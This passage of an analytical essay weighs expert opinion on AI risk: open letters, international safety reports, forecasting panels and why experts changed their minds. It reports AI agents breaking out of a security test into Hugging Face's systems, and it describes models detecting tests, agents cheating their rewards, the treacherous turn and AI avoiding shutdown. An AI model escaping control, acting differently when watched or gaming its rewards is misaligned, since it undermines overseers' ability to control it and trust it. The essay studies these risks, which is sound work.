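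Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, the 22-word extinction statement that Guterres later misreported. The organisers say on its web page that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they kept the statement short to overcome this. They confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and labelled each signatory as an AI scientist or another notable figure. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Bill Gates and the environmental writer Bill McKibben also signed, but their signatures are not evidence of what AI researchers think.

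This statement is only one line long, so a signature is clear evidence that the signer accepts the serious-work claim. It isn't evidence that they accept the other three. Sam Altman, for example, could sign it and keep building more powerful models without contradicting himself.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg Government reported on 22 October 2025, is almost as short but calls for a prohibition, a much stronger demand. One of the institute's pages gives a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another campaign group's petition, and another page gives 134,015. Even the supporters quoted in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), described the proposal differently. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "experts want to ban it", while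 Stuart Russell, who signed, says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Tegmark also said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo, and he seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including anyone undecided. In the poll, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe.

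AI lab employees organised the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for themselves and their colleagues. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 1,171 employees listed on the statement's website asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier ...". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but wanted the tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

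The letter's wording let people with very different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Both comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which praises the organisers for writing about "pacing" instead of a pause and for not spelling out the full existential threat. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers were about as explicit as they could be without losing important signatories.

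Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but objected to that trade. The opening sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models hacking companies, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it.

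Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication, which compares signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

The staff numbers presumably include lawyers, recruiters and others who don't work on models. The most senior people signed at a much higher rate. The other 96 per cent may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees probably risked little by signing, and a few may have felt their managers expected them to.

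The same companies can support letters with different emphases. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter that Microsoft had organised a few days earlier to defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The letter argued that relying on a few closed models compounds the risks. It won support from 235 companies, and later from OpenAI.

None of the four letters commits a signatory to the probability claim or the present-methods claim.

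| Letter | Deserves serious work | At least several per cent | Probably catastrophic with present methods | Slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes, though many signatories doubted the six-month pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes, for superintelligence |
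| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | No, only "a real risk" | No | No, only prepare to |

### Common knowledge

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A worry that every researcher holds privately is not common knowledge, even if each suspects the others share it.

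The difference matters when people will act only if others do. Suppose each of two labs would gain 10 if both slowed down, 6 if it raced (whatever the other did) and nothing if it slowed down alone. A lab should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Both would prefer a joint slowdown, yet both may race because each doubts the other. Telling each lab in confidence that the other is worried may not be enough, since each would still wonder what the other had heard. If their chief scientists sign the same public statement, each lab learns that the other is worried and that the other has learned the same about it.

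Common knowledge can't solve every such problem. If a lab could gain 12 by racing while its rival slowed down, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the labs' position. The labs would then need rules and a way to check that everyone was following them. The signatories asked for help developing such tools.

Open letters also help with the problem in Granovetter's model, where nobody wants to speak first, because organisers can collect names privately and publish them all at once. The Future of Life Institute had gathered hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry before it released the pause letter.

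The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement also said they wanted to create common knowledge. This is a sensible reason to sign, but it makes a signature weaker evidence of what someone believes, because a person who wants to coordinate will choose a text that others will accept rather than one that matches her own views. Only the content of the text becomes common knowledge. Since July, everyone in the industry has known that many leading scientists want the option of slowing down, but no one can tell from the list of signatures how many of them would use that option today.

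Both groups of organisers also referred to a "growing number" of experts and public figures who shared their concern. A list of signatures is a poor measure of such a trend, because people add their names far more often than they remove them.

### The International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chairs the resulting report. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The only broad consensus it reports on this risk is that the AI of the time lacked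 the capabilities to pose it.

That is an honest description of a divided field, but it leaves out how many experts held each view. The same words would fit whether 5 per cent or 80 per cent of them found loss of control implausible.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes this passage to show that experts lack a consensus on the likelihood of losing control. Its title uses "consensus" to mean agreement on what to research, and a 2026 edition kept the word. Someone who saw only the cover could easily misunderstand what the contributors had agreed on.

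Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition of the international report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. They considered whether AI systems had the capabilities to escape control, whether the systems tended to use them that way, and whether people deployed the systems where they could do so. They concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping control, but that the evidence was insufficient to show whether today's capabilities and tendencies would become dangerous. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they again found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

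More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to review the draft, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also commented, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Prominent sceptics took part, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser alongside Hinton and Russell. A disclaimer states that the report may not represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio, so it would be a mistake to count its hundred or so contributors as experts who agree with it.

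The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Scientists still assess the evidence and draft the reports. Each cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

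Government approval can make a summary blander, but it also makes the claims that remain more impressive. If an oil-exporting country accepts that people are warming the planet, it probably isn't doing so because the conclusion is convenient. The AI report didn't need governments' approval, so it could include findings that a government disliked, but that government could later ignore them without contradicting anything it had approved. A six-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI, as the events of 2026 showed.

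### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

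On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The conditions were a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to take this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

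These are nearly the same three factors that Bengio and his colleagues used in February, when they saw no immediate risk. The July incident explains much of the change in tone, but the definition had changed too. The UN panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they could later regain control. Bengio led both bodies, so their conclusions may not be independent.

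Oweke has other worries about the panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for it, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should decide its rules. Its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports, and four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies. But the panel's findings don't need UN approval, so neither governments nor UN officials can veto them.

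### Do these documents manufacture authority?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that the famous scientists who sign open letters lend legitimacy to speculation, which then influences policy. In September 2023, for example, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament. The review's search for papers was done in September 2024, so it doesn't cover experiments and incidents since then, but the argument about famous scientists doesn't depend on when the search was done.

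Official reports can also lend authority to a contested definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI that the UN panel's 40 experts agreed on. He thinks it leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and will make it harder for policymakers to hold those people responsible. In his view, the panel made a political choice while trying to be neutral. A reader who looks only for disagreement about risk would miss that choice, because the experts made it when they agreed on the definition.

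Documents can also gain authority by citing one another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early version of Bengio's report, cited the Center for AI Safety's statement to show that researchers took loss of control seriously. Bengio had signed that statement himself. Anyone who counts the two documents as separate signs of concern is counting some of the same people twice.

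The best reply to the critics is that the reports were open about all this. The interim report noted that the extinction statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. It described the likelihood of extreme failures as "highly contentious", cited researchers who saw little progress towards dangerous systems, and said that expert opinion "cannot replace research". When the 2025 edition came out, Bengio told Newsday that its hundred experts disagreed about what to expect from AI.

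This reply answers the charge that the writers hid disagreement, but it doesn't help much with readers who see only a headline. More specific documents would be harder to misquote. Organisers of a letter could ask signatories to tick separate boxes for the claims about serious work, probability, present methods and a slowdown, and publish how many people they had asked to sign. An official report could give the results of an anonymous vote among its writers on each disputed claim, instead of saying "some experts".

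### "Broad scientific consensus" as a condition

Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement want development prohibited at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it "will be done safely and controllably". They do not say whose agreement would count, how much would be needed, or who would decide.

The choice of group could determine the answer. AI safety attracts people who are worried about AI, so researchers in the field might never reach a consensus. Lab staff might agree much sooner, but many of them would become rich if the ban ended. A survey of machine-learning researchers would cover a broader group. Most of Grace's respondents were optimists, but someone can think a good outcome more likely than a bad one and still consider superintelligence far too dangerous to build. Governments could ask the UN panel to judge, but then they would probably fight over its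 membership much harder than they have so far.

A consensus that something is safe also needs different evidence from a consensus that it is dangerous. Engineers can agree that a bridge is dangerous after finding one bad crack, but before they call it safe they have to check everywhere a crack could be. Similarly, finding one reliable way for an AI system to escape control would show that it was dangerous, but showing that it was safe would mean ruling out every way it could escape.

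Testing can't easily show that a superintelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show at that confidence level that a catastrophe would happen less than once in 1,000 uses, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without one. The trials would have to resemble real use, and the system would have to behave the same way whether or not it was being watched. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models could sometimes detect when they were being tested. A superintelligence's first failure in a trial might also be a catastrophe that prevents any further testing.

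Scientists would therefore need to understand why a system was safe as well as observe that it had behaved well. One approach is a safety case, a structured argument meant to show with high confidence that a model is unlikely to defeat the controls on it. Developers might build such a case from mathematical proofs, a much better understanding of models' inner workings, and experiments on weaker systems. They would still have to show that findings from the weaker systems would hold for a superintelligence. The pessimists take the same uncertain step when they argue from today's models.

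It is also possible that neither consensus will form. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is safe, but only weak evidence that it would be catastrophic. The statement's condition would keep the ban in place while such uncertainty lasts. Russell thinks this is reasonable for a technology whose own developers say it might cause human extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases could reply that people would also die because of the delay, and that the ban might be permanent if there is no standard for meeting the condition and no one to judge whether it has been met.

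## Why experts have changed their minds about the danger

No consensus about superintelligence can form, in either direction, unless many experts change their minds, and some already have. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed in 2023, and in September 2026 Christiano warned that people could lose control of AI "in the very near term". Outsiders can learn something about the danger from these shifts if new evidence caused them, but much less if experts were following one another or if different people are now the most outspoken.

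A field can become more worried without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 researchers are worried. Over three years, 200 researchers leave, 60 of them worried, and 1,000 join, 500 of them worried. The field now has 740 worried researchers out of 1,800, so the share has risen from 30 to 41 per cent.

News coverage can give the same false impression. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former lab researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". But he has worked on AI safety for years, and a video of his current view is not evidence that he changed his mind.

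### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, and had come to suspect that the way computers already learned was better. The largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person. Identical copies of a model could also learn from different data and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do.

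Bengio described a similar change on his blog that August. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but after ChatGPT he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

Both men were surprised by how capable AI had become. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had originally argued that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous if somebody built one. Their argument included no prediction that language models would be the route to it or would be so good by 2023. ChatGPT was therefore good evidence that superintelligence might come sooner, but very little evidence about how it would behave. Bengio's view on control came from arguments that had been in print for years. It was reasonable of him to study them only once the problem looked close, but it means that his alarm was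 only partly a response to new facts.

Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other in reaction to the same few products, so their shifts count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

### Christiano in 2026

Christiano was worried long before 2026. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the 46 per cent that Grey and Segerie list for him also covered other ways of permanently ruining the future. His views changed in 2026 mostly on how soon he thought the danger might come. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He attributed his view to the recent trajectory of capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment". He thought that if AI systems took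 over AI research completely, the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade.

Ten weeks later he sounded more worried. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year. His estimate of the risk may have risen by less than headlines saying "about 10%" imply. That figure would be more than double his earlier 4 per cent, but 4 per cent is itself closer to 10 than to 1 when measured by ratio. He did cite new evidence, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems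 can do.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is "remarkably close" to one he might have outlined in 2016. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) notes that Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei that year. One problem it discussed was agents that find ways to collect their reward without doing what their designers wanted, which is close to what worries him now. This could mean that he saw the problem early, or that he has had the same picture for ten years and fits each new event into it.

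Christiano did, though, make a testable prediction about speed. He used to argue that AI would transform the world gradually, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate. If an intelligence explosion came by late 2027, there would be hardly any time for that slower doubling to happen first.

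Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change than Christiano did, and in early 2022 they recorded their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's expectations about pace by a likelihood ratio of at least 2, and neither man could adjust his forecast afterwards. Christiano's move towards shorter timelines looks like the right response to losing a bet of this kind.

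Social influence played some part too. Christiano's statement says that he "resonated with" an essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and calls his numbers "all-things-considered", a forecasters' term for estimates that take other people's opinions into account. The day after the podcast, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had added "further fuel" to a revision he was already making, since Christiano's words "carry considerable weight". Häggström also had reasons of his own and was open about Christiano's influence. Pachocki, Christiano and Häggström are therefore not three independent cases of an expert moving towards alarm. The extent of Christiano's influence is disputed. Under the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one commenter questioned another's description of him as the nearest thing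 to a leader of the "pragmatic" part of AI safety, because he had largely stopped taking part in its discussions when he joined the government.

### People who became less worried, or never were

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, became less worried, by contrast. He had worked on a British government programme that aimed to make AI safe through mathematical proof. In July 2026 he explained on an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), why his p(doom) had fallen to 5 per cent. He had also given up on global coordination, which would make most people in the field more pessimistic. He hopes that AI systems will recognise shared notions of what is good and band together to defend them. This hope concerns how advanced AI would behave, which is what pessimists and optimists mostly disagree about. But it depends partly on moral realism, the view that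 some moral claims are objectively true, and it is hard to name an experiment that would have changed his mind back.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has seen the same progress as everyone else but still doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent. In November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind AI 2027, on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected an argument and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Even a 20 per cent chance of something so drastic is cause for concern, and both thought the situation serious enough to need a much better plan.

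LeCun still has "zero concerns". Much of his confidence comes from his belief that language models don't understand the physical world and can't reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger. In 2022 he told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Later models answered such questions easily. LeCun could fairly reply that describing the physical world is different from understanding it, but he would then need a new test that would count against his view if a machine passed it.

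### Following the same people

Individual stories are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to have a panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the opening wave in the summer of 2025. Panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

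| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median forecast of AI's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median year when that horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 74 per cent stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15 per cent rose by more than that and 11 per cent fell by as much. That is about 40 people up and 29 down. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five, and some of the movement in both directions is probably people answering differently on a different day. The averages are better evidence of a change. Superforecasters started lower and rose about twice as much as experts, so the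 gap roughly halved.

Despite the title, Wave 8 can't show whether panellists brought forward their dates for AGI, because the institute repeated only the question about impact. The institute did ask about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, expected it in 2050. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is very different from the panel's forecast.

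We can track how individual forecasters have changed their dates. According to FutureSearch, a company that tracks such forecasts, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. They probably would not have moved later first if they had only been following their community's mood, though that mood was also a little more relaxed in 2025.

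The survey also covered METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

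Panellists who then expected faster progress would have had good reason. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar verdict about forecasts in general. But none of these questions was about danger. In the same wave, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many in the field relied on, told Wiblin in October 2025 that the more people expect AI to speed up research and invention, the more dangerous they tend to consider it. If she is right, evidence of fast progress will make people more worried, even if it shows nothing about how a superintelligence would treat them.

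### An experiment in persuasion

After its 2022 forecasting tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the resulting "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree design the test of their disagreement together. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read and discussed each other's arguments and made forecasts, and many spent dozens of hours on the project.

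Neither group changed its estimate much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, a difference of about 200 times in odds.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

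The disagreement didn't seem to come from either group being unaware of the other's arguments. The groups expected fairly similar things in the short run, and both thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how quickly AI would gain power over people and how well people would respond. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought the claim of danger was extraordinary and needed very strong evidence, while the worried group thought creating something smarter than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

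The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period. When asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group said 40. So people who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may disagree mostly about when the harm would come and how bad it would be.

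The researcher Ben Garfinkel had earlier offered an explanation that fits these results. When a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and argument can change people's views only so much, so where they end up depends largely on the probability they started with. He thought some worried people began near 50 per cent and asked for reasons to lower their estimate, whereas he began with a low estimate and needed arguments to raise it. He also suggested that the field might fear misaligned AI more than other dangers mainly because nobody can study it well enough to rule it out.

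His reasoning implies something about how opinion should move. Suppose you put a new risk at 10 per cent and think there is a 90 per cent chance that better understanding would lower your estimate to 1 per cent. For your present figure to be consistent, the other possibility has to be very bad:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × *y* = 10%, so *y* = 91%.

You should expect to become less worried, with a small chance of becoming very frightened. But you can't consistently expect to become more worried on average, because that would be a reason to raise your estimate of the danger today.

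### What misbehaving agents show

The most discussed evidence of 2026 was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. Christiano had long thought that training agents by rewarding results, as companies do, might motivate them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He wrote that the recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". In August, the campaign group PauseAI's *Into the endgame* went further and declared that the catastrophic threats the group had predicted were "no longer speculative".

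How much an incident like this should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if superintelligence would be dangerous than if it would be safe. Suppose an observer thinks there was an 80 per cent chance of something like it by mid-2026 if present methods lead to systems that would seize control, and a 40 per cent chance if they lead only to careless systems that people can correct. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who began at the worried group's 20 per cent should go to 33 per cent, and someone who began at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent should go to 0.24 per cent. Their estimates are now further apart in percentage points, although both people saw the same evidence. The sceptic would need seven or eight separate pieces of evidence this strong to reach the worried group's starting point.

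Someone who agrees with Newport would choose a lower ratio. If the incidents came from agents with hacking tools and few restrictions, they mainly show that companies ran reckless tests. That evidence about present systems and the people in charge of them matters a good deal for policy but less for the present-methods claim.

The same question arises for good behaviour. Present AI systems are mostly fairly nice, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how relevant that is to future systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. Whatever the answer, it has to apply to good and bad behaviour alike, so a pessimist who says that good behaviour in today's models is no evidence about superintelligence can't also treat the Hugging Face break-in as strong confirmation, and an optimist who cites the good behaviour can't dismiss the break-in.

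The incidents support a warning that people made in advance, but not the one that most alarmed the public. In the best-known version of the pessimists' argument, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn, an AI with bad aims behaves well while it is weak and attacks only when it can win. That theory wouldn't lead us to expect a clumsy break-in from a really dangerous schemer that was nowhere near strong enough to win. The break-in fits much better with the worry that rewarding results teaches agents to cheat, which was in print by 2016.

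### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, even a justified fear of superintelligence would spread mainly as new researchers joined the field.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the dead scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published around 8 per cent more on average, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work. They seem to have been reluctant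 to challenge the field's leader while the leader was alive.

The study measured who published and what they cited, so it can't show whether any survivor changed their mind. It also covers the life sciences, where laboratories and grants give a star unusual power over a field. Still, it supports a modest version of Planck's claim, in which leaders hold back newcomers with other ideas.

AI doesn't fit the stronger version well. Hinton was 75 when he changed his mind, and he had more at stake in neural networks than almost anyone. Machine learning researchers also didn't become noticeably more afraid as many younger people joined the field, since the medians in Grace's surveys hardly moved. The modest version may apply better to AI safety itself, where work on existing models grew as MIRI withdrew from technical research. That is roughly what Azoulay and his colleagues would predict when a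 dominant group leaves a field, but Hubinger's explanation, that researchers finally had capable models to experiment on, fits just as well.

### Signs that evidence is responsible

A shift in opinion is hard to dismiss as fashion when it follows results that people named in advance. The Olympiad forecasts are one example. Another is a 2025 dialogue in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, in which Cotra and the sceptic Narayanan discussed what they might see that year that would suggest AI was transferring its skills to new tasks better than expected. Kokotajlo and Erdil have now made predictions for 2027, and at least one of them should prove wrong by the end of that year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

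People can agree on a result and still dispute what it means. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute for this reason. Researchers were getting better at measuring whether AI can do AI research, but they disagreed about whether the answer implied an economic transformation or something much smaller. A useful prediction therefore has to include what the forecaster will conclude from each outcome.

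A shift is also more credible if it occurs among people who began on opposite sides. The superforecasters in LEAP started out expecting less of AI than the experts did and moved further, which looks like a response to events. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the worried and the sceptical changed their views on catastrophe itself almost not at all, and the LEAP panel has not yet repeated a question about danger that would show whether 2026 changed this.

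Some people should also move the other way, as Dalrymple did, and as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in 2025 on their forecast dates. This sign is the weakest of the three, because one big surprise can rightly push everyone in the same direction. A long series of small steps, all towards alarm, would be more suspicious, because anyone who could predict the later steps should have taken them all at once.

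By these standards, evidence explains much of the move towards earlier dates, but much less of any change in how dangerous people think a superintelligence would be once it existed. On the question of danger, even an accurate forecasting record can mislead. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews explains that he now has "much, much more" trust in the people who predicted transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago, partly because Cotra and others forecast the events of 2025 so well. That is a sensible reason to believe them about next year's models, but it is a reason to believe them about extinction only if the two kinds of forecast need the same skill. The institute could learn something about this quite cheaply by surveying the 22 people from 2023 again.

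## How accurate experts have been about AI and other long-range questions

Researchers have been checking experts' forecasts for about forty years, though nobody can check a forecast of human extinction. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement raised the question of what "expert" meant.

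Tetlock spent two decades collecting about 28,000 predictions from 284 academics, officials and journalists, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that for each question, Tetlock offered three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked the expert to divide ten points among them.

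Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that political experts, on average, barely beat a "chimp" that gave every outcome one chance in three. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but extra years of experience did not. Most experts did only marginally better than chance when forecasting five years ahead, according to Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

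How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* explains that Tetlock divided them into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. The foxes, whose speech was full of "although" and "however", had modest but real insight. Both sides of the AI debate have hedgehogs, some of whom derive the whole future from instrumental convergence and others from the long history of overhyped technology.

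### Scoring a forecast

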